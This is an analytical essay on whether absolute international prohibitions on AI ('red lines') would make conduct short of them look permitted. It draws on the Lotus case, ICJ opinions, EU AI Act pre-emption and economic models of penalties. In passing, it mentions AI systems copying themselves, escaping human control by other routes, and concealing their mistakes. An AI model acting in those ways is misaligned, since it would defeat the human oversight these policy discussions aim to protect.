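# How absolute prohibitions on AI can make everything short of them look acceptable

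## What AI red lines are and what the worry about them claims

An AI red line is a specific use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that a law, treaty or policy prohibits under all circumstances. Campaigners, scientists and some governments want states to agree on a short list of red lines, covering, for example, nuclear launch decisions and AI systems that copy themselves. One worry is that a short list of absolute bans could make everything outside it look acceptable. Companies and governments would keep to the list, do little more, and cite their compliance as evidence that their systems are safe. Whether that would happen depends partly on what other laws apply and partly on how people, firms and states behave when a rule sets a fixed limit.

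### Uses, behaviours and neighbouring kinds of limit

The definition of red lines used here comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign whose organisers describe them as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Some red lines ban a use of AI, which restricts people. In one of the campaign's examples, nobody may delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. Others ban a behaviour, which restricts the system and so, in practice, its designers. The standard example is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human authorisation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of leading scientists in Beijing, includes that ban and extends it to a system that builds new AI systems as able as itself.

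Banned uses and banned behaviours are enforced differently. Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council explain in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that authorities would usually punish a banned use after the event, as they do with most human misconduct, whereas they can also set design requirements to address a banned behaviour before a system is released. Most of the prohibitions that states have written concern uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the use-based prohibitions in the places it covered are in binding law, and that about half specify a way to detect breaches. The international debate, by contrast, is largely about what AI systems are able to do.

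That focus on ability makes it easy to confuse red lines with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. If a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, for example, a threshold would require the developer to add protections but allow release once they were good enough. A red line would forbid release however good the protections were. The companies that signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 promised conditional thresholds, at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws the same contrast from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". Campaigners sometimes confuse the two. The Global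 Call's organisers cite the Seoul thresholds and several companies' internal safety frameworks as evidence that red lines are already emerging, although most of what those documents contain is conditional.

A limit on training compute caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, regardless of what the finished model does. Regulators like compute figures because they can check them before anyone knows how capable the model is. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

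### Bright lines and standards, floors and ceilings

A rule that every rented house must have a smoke alarm on each storey is a bright-line rule, because its boundary is precise and an inspector can check it by counting alarms. If the law instead requires landlords to take reasonable care to protect tenants from fire, it sets a standard, and somebody has to judge whether old wiring or a blocked back door breaches it.

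The alarm rule is also a floor, a minimum that landlords are free to exceed and that a good one will. It turns into a ceiling if landlords fit the alarms and stop there, and if a tenant who complains about the wiring hears that the house has passed its inspection. Not a word of the rule need change for this to happen. (In arms control "ceiling" has a second sense, a numerical maximum on weapons.)

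A red line is an absolute prohibition, but it need not be a bright line, meaning a precise one. The EU AI Act's prohibitions, which have applied since 2 February 2025 and cover practices such as social scoring, are absolute in form. Yet applying them takes a case-by-case assessment, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. They can also be narrower than a headline suggests. The ban on predicting whether an individual will offend leaves some crime-forecasting systems lawful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Proposed red lines also require judgment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sets out a supreme rule against gross harm and the evasion of human control, but acknowledges that nobody can apply those terms mechanically.

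Making a red line precise can make it too narrow. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the risk that prompted it. For example, the rule "no system may copy its own weights to an outside server" is testable, but it leaves out every other way of escaping control. To address this problem, the organisers propose in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* to draw one boundary around what is clearly acceptable and another around what is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

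How clearly a red line is defined matters for this worry, because an actor can stop just short of a line only if it knows where the line is. A vague prohibition may keep cautious companies well away from it, but it may also let a bolder company claim that it never crossed the line.

### The Global Call and the state of international talks

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, manage the Global Call. It began on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session, with more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations; the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In their more detailed plan, the organisers hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement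 by willing ministers launching treaty talks, by that date.

The campaign does not endorse a particular list of red lines and leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identified the same areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Proponents call red lines a "minimum baseline", in effect promising that they will not be the only limits on AI.

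By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on international red lines for AI. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for them in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026), but the documents that governments have signed mostly cover other measures. Later in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They promised common evaluation methods, incident reporting and mechanisms for shutting models down, but the text lists no prohibitions. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign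 (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Diplomats have been discussing a prohibition on autonomous weapons for years, but a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without opening treaty negotiations. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and states settled for elaborating "an instrument" by consensus, with no agreed content or legal status (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). In September, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), which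 moved the target date to late 2027.

The worry concerns a global list of red lines that does not yet exist. Internationally, governments have so far made general promises to manage risk without any absolute bans, which is nearly the opposite of the situation the worry describes. For now, researchers can look for the effect in the EU's prohibitions and in the red lines that companies set for themselves.

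### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry is that when an agreement bans a few things, actors will come to treat everything else as permitted. Their conduct short of the ban would then get worse or stop improving, and they would cite their compliance with the ban as proof that their systems are safe.

If a treaty banned only unauthorised self-replication, a developer could confirm that its model cannot copy itself and spend less than before on finding out whether the model conceals its mistakes. The developer could still truthfully tell a regulator that the product complies with international AI safety law.

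A version of this complaint appeared in 2026 about a real case. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) records that the department rejected those limits on 27 February. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Amnesty International Report Leaves Door Open for Anthropic Murderbots*, reads the two refusals as leaving a "yes" to choosing and ranking targets, provided that a human presses the button. The post attributes this pattern to legal liability, since people killed abroad cannot sue. That is a claim about the company's motives, and it would take other evidence to show that the two refusals made targeting work look more acceptable than if Anthropic had refused nothing.

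Other critics of AI red lines make different complaints. David Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects to lines that nobody can enforce, because actors cross them and then redraw them further out. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (April 2026) argues that a list of forbidden outputs can never be long enough, so new harms keep leading to new entries. These complaints concern enforcement and coverage, whereas the worry examined here would remain even if everyone obeyed every line. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience requires clear limits* makes the opposite claim, that societies without clear limits come to regard harmful practices as normal. Fuller versions of the worry appear in writing on law, arms control and regulation, which is also the source of most of the argument and nearly all of the evidence applied to AI.

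Any of the claims can be false while the others are true. The ban may never take effect, or may take effect but not be enforced, though even an unenforced ban can be good publicity.

Whether red lines permit everything they don't prohibit depends on the surrounding law. In international law, one relevant idea is the Lotus principle, from a 1927 court case, which holds that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital (2026) maintains that red lines apply existing human rights law to AI and create no new obligations. If so, existing duties still apply whether or not a red line prohibits the conduct. Engineers and managers may still believe that anything short of a red line is allowed, and they could act on that belief.

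A company can regard something as permitted and still not do it, because customers, insurers or its own staff would object. And if companies behaved worse after a ban, that wouldn't show that the ban was the cause. AI developers compete hard with one another, and competition could weaken their safety work under any set of rules or none.

The last claim, that developers offer compliance as proof of safety, depends on an audience that accepts the proof. A regulator who knows that the treaty covers only self-replication can ask about other risks. But this claim can be true even if the others are false. A developer may advertise its compliance without having changed its conduct, and the harm is then that buyers and the public trust it more than they should. So even good evidence about one claim settles little about the others. Finding that many firms do only what the law requires, for example,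 does not show that anyone mistakes the legal minimum for safety.

### The choice of comparison

Even if all four claims were true, it would not follow that red lines do harm on balance, because that depends on what would have been in place instead. In the invented figures below, an AI industry with no rules causes 100 units of harm, 60 of them from practices that a red line would ban.

| Rule in force | Harm from the banned practices | Harm from everything else | Total |
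|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Red line only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| General duty of care only | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Red line and general duty | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With the red line alone, harm from conduct short of the line rises by a quarter, from 40 to 50, as the worry predicts. Total harm still falls by half, to 50. A general duty of care reduces it further, to 35, even though, unlike the line, it does not eliminate the gravest practices completely. If the duty survives alongside the line, total harm is lower than under either one alone. Other numbers would change the ranking. If the banned practices could kill millions of people, the harm from them would outweigh everything else in the table, which is roughly how proponents of red lines see the matter.

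The worry therefore weakens the case for red lines most if a red line displaces a broader duty that actors already have or would otherwise have taken on. This can happen if negotiators have time and goodwill for only one agreement, if a court reads a list of bans as complete, or if a regulator assigns its few inspectors to the items that are easiest to check. But displacement is not inevitable. The EU placed its prohibitions at the top of a layered scheme, with duties for less dangerous systems underneath.

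A red line can even strengthen the duty around it. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) argue that an impact assessment has consequences only if "no go" is a possible result. A developer who knows a system will be approved whatever the assessors find has little reason to look hard. But this requires somebody to have the power to refuse, and a short fixed list grants that power only for the items on it.

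People disagree about what AI rules would realistically exist without red lines. Someone who thinks governments were about to impose a strong general duty of care on developers will see a narrow treaty as a loss. Someone who looks at the Geneva result, or at the American position, may conclude that without red lines there would be no binding international rule at all. The Paris text falls between these two possibilities. It is broad, but its signatories promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them so much discretion that little would be lost if a red line displaced that duty.

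## Whether international law permits whatever a treaty does not ban

If states agree on red lines for AI, a government planning something just short of one will probably cite the Lotus principle and say that no rule prohibits its plan. Lawyers still argue from the principle, and international judges reasoned similarly as recently as 2010. But treaties contain only some of the rules that could prohibit the conduct. Custom, meaning practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, can also bind states that have signed no treaty.

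### The Lotus case

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas off Lesbos. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the collier's captain. A criminal court convicted both men and sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try Demons for what had happened aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which ruled in September 1927.

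The case depended on whether Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction, as France argued, or could prosecute unless a rule forbade it, as Turkey argued. The judges agreed with Turkey. They reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, as expressed in treaties or accepted custom, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." They looked for a prohibition in scholarly writing, earlier cases and treaties, found none, and concluded that Turkey had not broken international law.

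The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests. France and Turkey had agreed to ask whether Turkey had acted contrary to international law, so the question put to the judges was already about prohibitions. The judges also recognised an opposite default, that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. A police force that sent officers abroad to seize a company's AI servers could not justify the seizure on the ground that no treaty mentions AI servers.

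The twelve judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. One of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, disagreed only because of the prosecution's connection with one article of the Turkish penal code, so the judges were less evenly divided over the main reasoning than over the outcome. Judge Loder, a former president of the Court, rejected the principle itself. He summarized Turkey's argument as "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established Custom", and thought this contrary to the spirit of international law, which is largely unwritten. Even under that version of the principle, custom can prohibit what no treaty does, so a state that relies on Lotus has to show more than a gap in one treaty.

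Another part of the judgment supports the case for red lines. France had argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions, which showed that they thought they had no right to. The judges replied that abstaining creates a custom only when states abstain out of a sense of duty. By the same reasoning, governments could keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions for decades, purely from caution, without creating a rule against it. A written rule would remove any doubt about whether they were obliged to do so.

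### Nuclear weapons and Kosovo

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is permitted in any circumstance under international law. Several states objected to the word "permitted". Citing Lotus, they argued that they were free to use the weapons unless somebody could point to a prohibition. The Court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), set the argument aside because the nuclear-armed states taking part had accepted, or at least had not disputed, that humanitarian law (the rules on how armed forces may fight) already limited what they could do.

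The Court still worked much as its predecessor had. It observed that weapons become illegal through prohibitions and need no prior authorisation, and it went looking for a prohibition. By eleven votes to three it found no comprehensive ban. All the judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with humanitarian law. On whether any use could comply, they split seven to seven. The president's casting vote produced the conclusion that use would generally break the law of war, but that the Court could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. (Three of the seven judges who voted against that conclusion had also voted against the finding that no ban existed, so the tie does not mean that half the Court thought nuclear weapons lawful.)

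The states also argued over what partial regulation implied. By 1996 they had concluded treaties on testing nuclear weapons, on possessing them and on keeping them out of particular regions. Opponents of the weapons read these treaties as evidence of an emerging general ban. Defenders argued that since the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that five states possess nuclear weapons, it must also accept that those states may sometimes use them. A treaty on red lines would leave AI partly regulated too, and the worry is that it could likewise be read as accepting what it does not ban.

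The International Court of Justice did not adopt the defenders' inference. It held that the treaties foreshadowed a general ban without amounting to one. But it gave some weight to how states had treated the gaps. It noted that the nuclear-armed states had reserved a right to use the weapons in certain circumstances, even within the regional treaties, and that the other parties to two of those treaties had not objected. It mentioned the reservations again when it explained why it could not rule on the use of nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence. The Court gave no weight to the omission of nuclear weapons from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The negotiators had held no substantive debate on them, and the Court refused to draw any legal conclusion from that.

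The Lotus approach returned in 2010, after the General Assembly had asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia was "in accordance with international law". The Court replied that the answer depended on whether international law prohibited the declaration. Muharremi's *A Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo* explains that the judges checked it against general international law, a Security Council resolution and the rules of Kosovo's interim administration, and found no violation. The blog post *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010) points out that the principal opinion never cites the Lotus case. The case note *Kosovo Advisory Opinion* stresses that the Court did not call the declaration acceptable under international law.

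Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the Court's answer and most of its reasoning, but thought this part of its method obsolete. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he wrote that the Court had given everything that no rule expressly prohibits "the same colour of legality". The law makes finer distinctions. It may merely tolerate an act, permit it, or treat it as desirable. It may also be deliberately neutral about an act, or states may not yet have regulated it, and in either case one can accurately say only that the act is not illegal.

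A state with a positive right to do something can insist that other states respect it, whereas a state whose conduct is merely not illegal cannot complain when others criticise it, refuse to sell it chips or negotiate a ban. A single judge's declaration is not binding, and the majority saw no need for the distinction. But Simma describes the same inference that people worry about with red lines, from "no red line covers this" to "international law allows this".

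### Duties that fill the gaps

A state that has complied with every AI treaty it signed would still have a duty to other states not to let serious harm cross its borders. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. In 1996 the Court described a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take the measures a responsible government would take in the circumstances, but it doesn't automatically break the law whenever harm occurs.

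Due diligence also requires governments to regulate private companies, which build most advanced AI systems. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, a commentary from the Centre for International Law, summarises Jon Truby's argument that due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life all support coordinated action on superintelligent AI before a crisis. His argument extends existing law, and a government could contest it. Judges worked out most of the detail in cases about pollution, where a river or the wind carries the damage across a border. A model that anyone can download does harm by less obvious routes, often through the decisions of people who have no connection to the state where it was built.

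Human rights law applies in peace and, for the most part, in war. In 1996 the Court confirmed that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues during hostilities, although whether a killing is arbitrary then depends on the law of armed conflict. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. Its negotiators exempted national security and most private-sector activity, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). A government that uses AI to select people for surveillance may therefore fall outside the AI treaty but still be bound by the older European Convention on Human Rights.

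In the law of war, the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, provides that in cases treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This comes close to directly contradicting the idea that whatever a treaty does not ban is permitted. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has on its own. Some think public conscience could make a weapon illegal without any treaty, while others read the clause as a reminder that custom still applies. The 1996 judges called it an effective way of dealing with new military technology and cited it to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons, but they did not derive a ban from it.

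### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

A treaty could still threaten these duties if judges treated it as the complete law on its subject, under the principle that a specific rule displaces a general one (*lex specialis*). Some high-emitting countries made an argument of this kind about the climate treaties, and the International Court of Justice rejected it on 23 July 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The Court held that states' climate duties also come from custom and from other treaties, according to the case summary in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). All fifteen judges agreed, making this only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years, by the American Society of International Law's count.

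In the text that the United Nations (2025) circulated to the General Assembly, the Court treated a state's full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties as evidence that it substantially meets its customary duties to prevent significant harm and to cooperate. Compliance does not by itself fulfil those duties, because they exist independently of the treaties, so the Court left room for others to rebut that evidence.

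Compliance with an AI treaty would be better evidence of a state's diligence if the treaty covered more of the problem. The climate treaties deal with greenhouse gas emissions as a whole and require states to keep preparing new plans to cut them. A treaty that banned only self-replicating AI would leave out most of the ways a model can cause serious harm abroad, so complying with it would show very little about a state's diligence in general.

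Under the opinion, a specific treaty can still displace a general duty if the two actually conflict or if the parties evidently meant one to exclude the other. States negotiating an AI treaty could therefore specify whether it replaces their general duties or leaves them in force.

Complying with one instrument can also satisfy another because negotiators plan for it. Hoxtell found from interviews that, while the Council of Europe was drafting its convention, EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy their obligations under the convention. European negotiators then accepted a looser text to attract more countries. This did not weaken the rules within the EU, but it meant weaker obligations for countries without their own AI laws.

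The surviving duties have an obvious weakness because they are standards. A developer's home government can quickly check whether its law bans self-replication, but it may argue for years about whether its supervision was diligent. An injured state would need a court with jurisdiction over the other state and proof that better supervision would have prevented the harm. Even the climate opinion is not binding, although the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright credits it with substantial legal and political weight in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. So a government that treats an AI treaty as the limit of its duties is wrong about the law, but a court may never rule against it.

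### A worked example: nuclear launch and targeting advice

Suppose states adopt a treaty whose only rule is that no party may give an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. One party then equips its air force with an AI system that ranks targets for conventional strikes, and an officer approves or rejects each target. The treaty does not mention targeting advice.

If no other rule forbids AI advice as such, the state may build, buy and test the system without anyone's permission. The EU's AI Act would not stop even an EU member state from doing so, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

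The state has less freedom once it uses the system in a war. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It also requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. These duties apply whether an officer or a computer proposed the target. If officers approve a strike every twenty seconds from a list they cannot check, their state probably breaks the duty to verify, even if it fully complies with the nuclear treaty. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of any new weapon or method of warfare before they adopt it, though a government might dispute whether software that only gives advice counts as either.

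Suppose the software recommends a nuclear strike, and a head of government has four minutes to accept. Read literally, the treaty still permits this, because a human gives the order. But states must interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose, so other parties could object that a leader who merely confirms a machine's proposal has in effect handed over the authority. Under the 1996 finding, using nuclear weapons would also generally break the law of war, regardless of who or what recommended it.

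Whether the state could cite the treaty in its own defence depends on how the gap came about. If the negotiators never discussed targeting advice, the omission proves nothing, as with the omission of nuclear weapons from Additional Protocol I. The position would change if delegates had debated a ban on targeting advice and dropped it. It would also change if the state had announced, on joining, that it would go on using AI for targeting, and nobody had protested. The state would then have something like the reservations that the judges noted in 1996. It still could not say that the treaty authorised its conduct, but it could argue more convincingly that no customary ban had formed. A narrow treaty might therefore slow the growth of a wider rule. Negotiators could guard against that by recording that they meant nothing by what they left out.

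Other states can push custom in the opposite direction by voting for a ban and objecting to what the treaty leaves open. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 on autonomous weapons, according to Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*. The 1996 judges accepted that such resolutions can be evidence of a customary rule, but they discounted those against nuclear weapons, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained and partly because powerful states still relied on nuclear deterrence. Only five states voted against the autonomous weapons resolution, but a resolution that asks for a new treaty is weak evidence that a ban already exists.

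### Laws that turn a floor into a ceiling on purpose

The Lotus principle concerns states, but the companies that build AI are subject mostly to domestic law, under which a legislature can set a minimum requirement and prohibit stricter ones.

In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. When Congress sets a safety rule, it can make the rule a floor by letting states require more, or a ceiling by forbidding them to. In 1976 it barred states from adding to the federal safety requirements for medical devices. A heart catheter later burst inside Charles Riegel, who sued the manufacturer under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute blocked his claims because the federal regulator had approved the catheter and the claims would have imposed further requirements.

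The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that a federal floor lets state legislatures, regulators and courts respond to a danger that the federal government missed. A federal ceiling prevents this, so an error or an outdated rule stays in place until the federal government corrects it. The difference matters greatly for AI because a list of prohibited uses may be out of date within a year or two of its adoption.

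In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, with no general federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws, except those on child protection. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the main decision lies with Congress. If Congress passed a short list of banned AI uses and barred the states from adding to it, companies could truthfully say that states had no power to ban anything else.

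The European Union has a similar device, full harmonisation, under which member states may not go beyond an EU law within the area it covers. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that full harmonisation could pre-empt legitimate national AI policy. The draft applied to AI systems in general but placed most of its duties on high-risk ones. EU law might therefore require almost nothing of other systems while preventing member states from requiring more. Here an omission could in fact work as a permission, because member states would lose the power to fill the gap.

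The Act as adopted keeps much of that structure. Its opening recital rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act authorises them. The Act allows member states, for instance, to protect workers more strongly when employers use AI and to pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Article 5, which contains the EU's red lines, ends with a saving clause (paragraph 8), under which the article does not affect prohibitions that apply where an AI practice infringes other EU law. A company therefore cannot treat the article's list of prohibitions as complete. For example, a scoring system may fall outside the ban on social scoring and still be unlawful because its operator has no legal basis for processing the personal data. This example is in line with the European Commission's guidelines, which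 the Future of Privacy Forum analyses.

But paragraph 8 protects only EU law. It does not restore the power that member states lose through harmonisation to ban further AI practices. A government that finds the list too short generally has to persuade the rest of the Union to lengthen it. Several governments were trying to do that in early 2026, proposing to prohibit AI practices involving intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

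## How a penalty at one fixed point shapes what an actor chooses

When a law punishes companies for crossing a line, each company still has to decide how close to get. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for accidents and pollution. An example with invented numbers is enough to show their main results.

### One company under five rules

Suppose a company is deciding how much risk to take with an AI system, for instance by shortening testing before release. Call the amount of risk x. The company gains 12x − x², and other people suffer harm of x². The first unit of risk is worth 11 to the company and the second only 9, because the easiest savings come first. Beyond x = 6, further risk costs the company more than it saves. Each additional unit of risk harms other people more than the one before.

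With no rule, the company considers only its own gain and picks 6. It gains 36 and causes 36 of harm, so the net benefit to everyone is zero.

Now suppose a legislature draws a line at 5, a regulator measures risk exactly, and anyone over the line pays a penalty of 20. The company would keep 16 if it stayed at 6 and 35 if it moved to 5, so it moves to 5. It goes no lower because that would reduce its gains without avoiding any further penalty. The move from 6 to 5 reduces the company's gains by 1 and the harm to other people by 11.

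In the third case, the regulator's readings can be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A company at 5 has an even chance of paying the penalty, so its expected penalty is 10. At 4, the highest possible reading is 5, so the company never pays the penalty. Moving from 5 to 4 gives up 3 in gains but avoids the expected penalty of 10, so the company chooses 4.

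If the legislature instead removes the line and makes the company pay for all the harm it does, the company keeps 12x − 2x², which is greatest at x = 3. That level is also best for everyone together, because the company now bears other people's losses. If the legislature then restores the line at 5 and keeps liability, the company stays at 3, because its best choice is already well below the line.

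| Rule | Risk chosen (x) | Company's gain | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Line at 5, exact measurement | 5 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Line at 5, readings wrong by up to 1 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Full liability for harm | 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Full liability and line at 5 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 |

A red line reduces the risk taken by a company that would otherwise have crossed it, but gives a more cautious company no reason to take more. A firm that earns 8x − x² from taking risk x picks 4 when there is no rule, and still picks 4 after the legislature draws a line at 5, because moving up to the line would lower its profit. So if conduct short of a red line does get worse, as people worry it will, the cause must be something other than the penalty.

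The company in the second case also responds much more to the position of the line than to the size of the penalty. Raising the penalty from 20 to 200 changes nothing, but moving the line to 4 makes the company lower its risk to 4. Robert Cooter explained this in his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", summarised in *Regulation* (1985) as "The Carrot and the Stick". A sanction makes costs jump at one point, so most people stay on the safe side of it and moderate changes in the penalty don't affect them. A price rises gradually with the harm, so people respond to every change in it. If the company had to pay double for the harm it did, it would cut its risk from 3 to 2.

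Cooter recommended sanctions where officials know how people should behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices where they can measure the harm but don't know how people should behave. Sanctions are well suited to a ban on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, but not to most everyday harms from AI products, where nobody knows in advance exactly how much risk is right.

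### When a line replaces liability

In the last row of the table, the company had to obey the line and also pay for harm. A legislature might instead offer a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who meet a stated requirement from further liability. If any company at or below 5 is safe from lawsuits, the company in the example moves from 3 back up to 5. Harm rises from 9 to 25, and the net benefit falls from 18 to 10. The more cautious firm also takes more risk, moving from 2 back up to 4, which is still below the line.

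The result is worse if the line marks only extreme conduct, as red lines are meant to. With a safe harbour for everyone below 8, the company chooses 6, and the outcome is the same as with no rule. The *Riegel* decision gave makers of federally approved medical devices a similar protection.

A shield does no damage of this kind if the line is in the right place, and much of ordinary accident law depends on that. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, distinguishes strict liability, under which injurers pay for all the harm they cause, from negligence, under which they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. If the courts set that standard at 3, the company chooses 3, because a lower level would sacrifice gains and a higher one would make it liable. In 1973 the economist John Brown showed that both rules lead injurers to take the right amount of care. But under negligence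 the courts must work out the right level of care and find out what the injurer did, while under strict liability they need only observe the harm. People who draft a list of red lines are deciding what is intolerable rather than how much care is enough, so such a list is a poor basis for a safe harbour.

Even a well-placed standard usually governs how carefully people act but not how often. A company that keeps each product at 3 pays no penalty, even though each product does 9 of harm. It will therefore launch one more product that earns it only 4. Shavell points out that the same gap appears wherever courts find it hard to include some behaviour in the standard, such as research and development.

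Liability has a weakness too, because injurers may be unable to pay. If the company in the example has assets of only 10, it can lose no more than 10, so it does better to take a risk of 6 and keep 26 than to take a risk of 3 and keep 18. A fine for crossing the line at 5 would not help, because the company would have nothing left to pay it with. A regulator who could block the product's release would still hold the company to 5. This is a strong argument for having red lines alongside liability, because the harms that most concern proponents of red lines, such as an engineered pandemic, would exceed any developer's assets.

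### Lines whose position is uncertain

The company in the third case kept a safety margin only because the penalty was large. With the same measurement error and a penalty of only 2, it would choose 5.5, which is past the line. With exact measurement, the same penalty would have held it to 5. Imprecise enforcement therefore makes companies more careful when the penalty is heavy and less careful when it is light.

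In law, the uncertainty is often about the standard itself. A company told to take reasonable care cannot be sure how much care a court will later require. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference for the finding that such uncertainty can produce either too much care or too little. A working paper from the year before, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), gives the mathematics. A careless company may escape punishment, which weakens its reason to be careful, but each extra bit of care also raises its chance of paying nothing, which strengthens that reason.

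To see which effect wins, write L(x) for the harm and F(x) for the probability that the court's line turns out to be below x, so that the company is liable for all of L(x). At the socially best level x\*, Calfee and Craswell calculate

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*),

where the dashes denote rates of change. A positive result means that the company will take too much risk, and a negative one that it will take too little. In the example x\* is 3, L is 9 and L′ is 6. If the court's line is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 4, the result is ½ × 6 − ½ × 9 = −1.5, and the company is slightly too careful, choosing about 2.8. If the line could fall anywhere between 0 and 6, the result is ½ × 6 − ⅙ × 9 = +1.5, and it chooses about 3.3. The courts are right on average in both cases. A little vagueness makes the company cautious, while a lot of it makes caution less worthwhile.

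Actors have an incentive to keep some distance from the line because the penalty jumps there. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which violators pay only for the harm beyond the permitted amount. The penalty for a small breach is then almost nothing, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care. A red line backed by fines that start near zero would have the same defect.

A common rule of thumb for setting a fine is to divide the harm by the chance of being caught. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, found that the best fine can be higher or lower than this if every offender pays the same amount.

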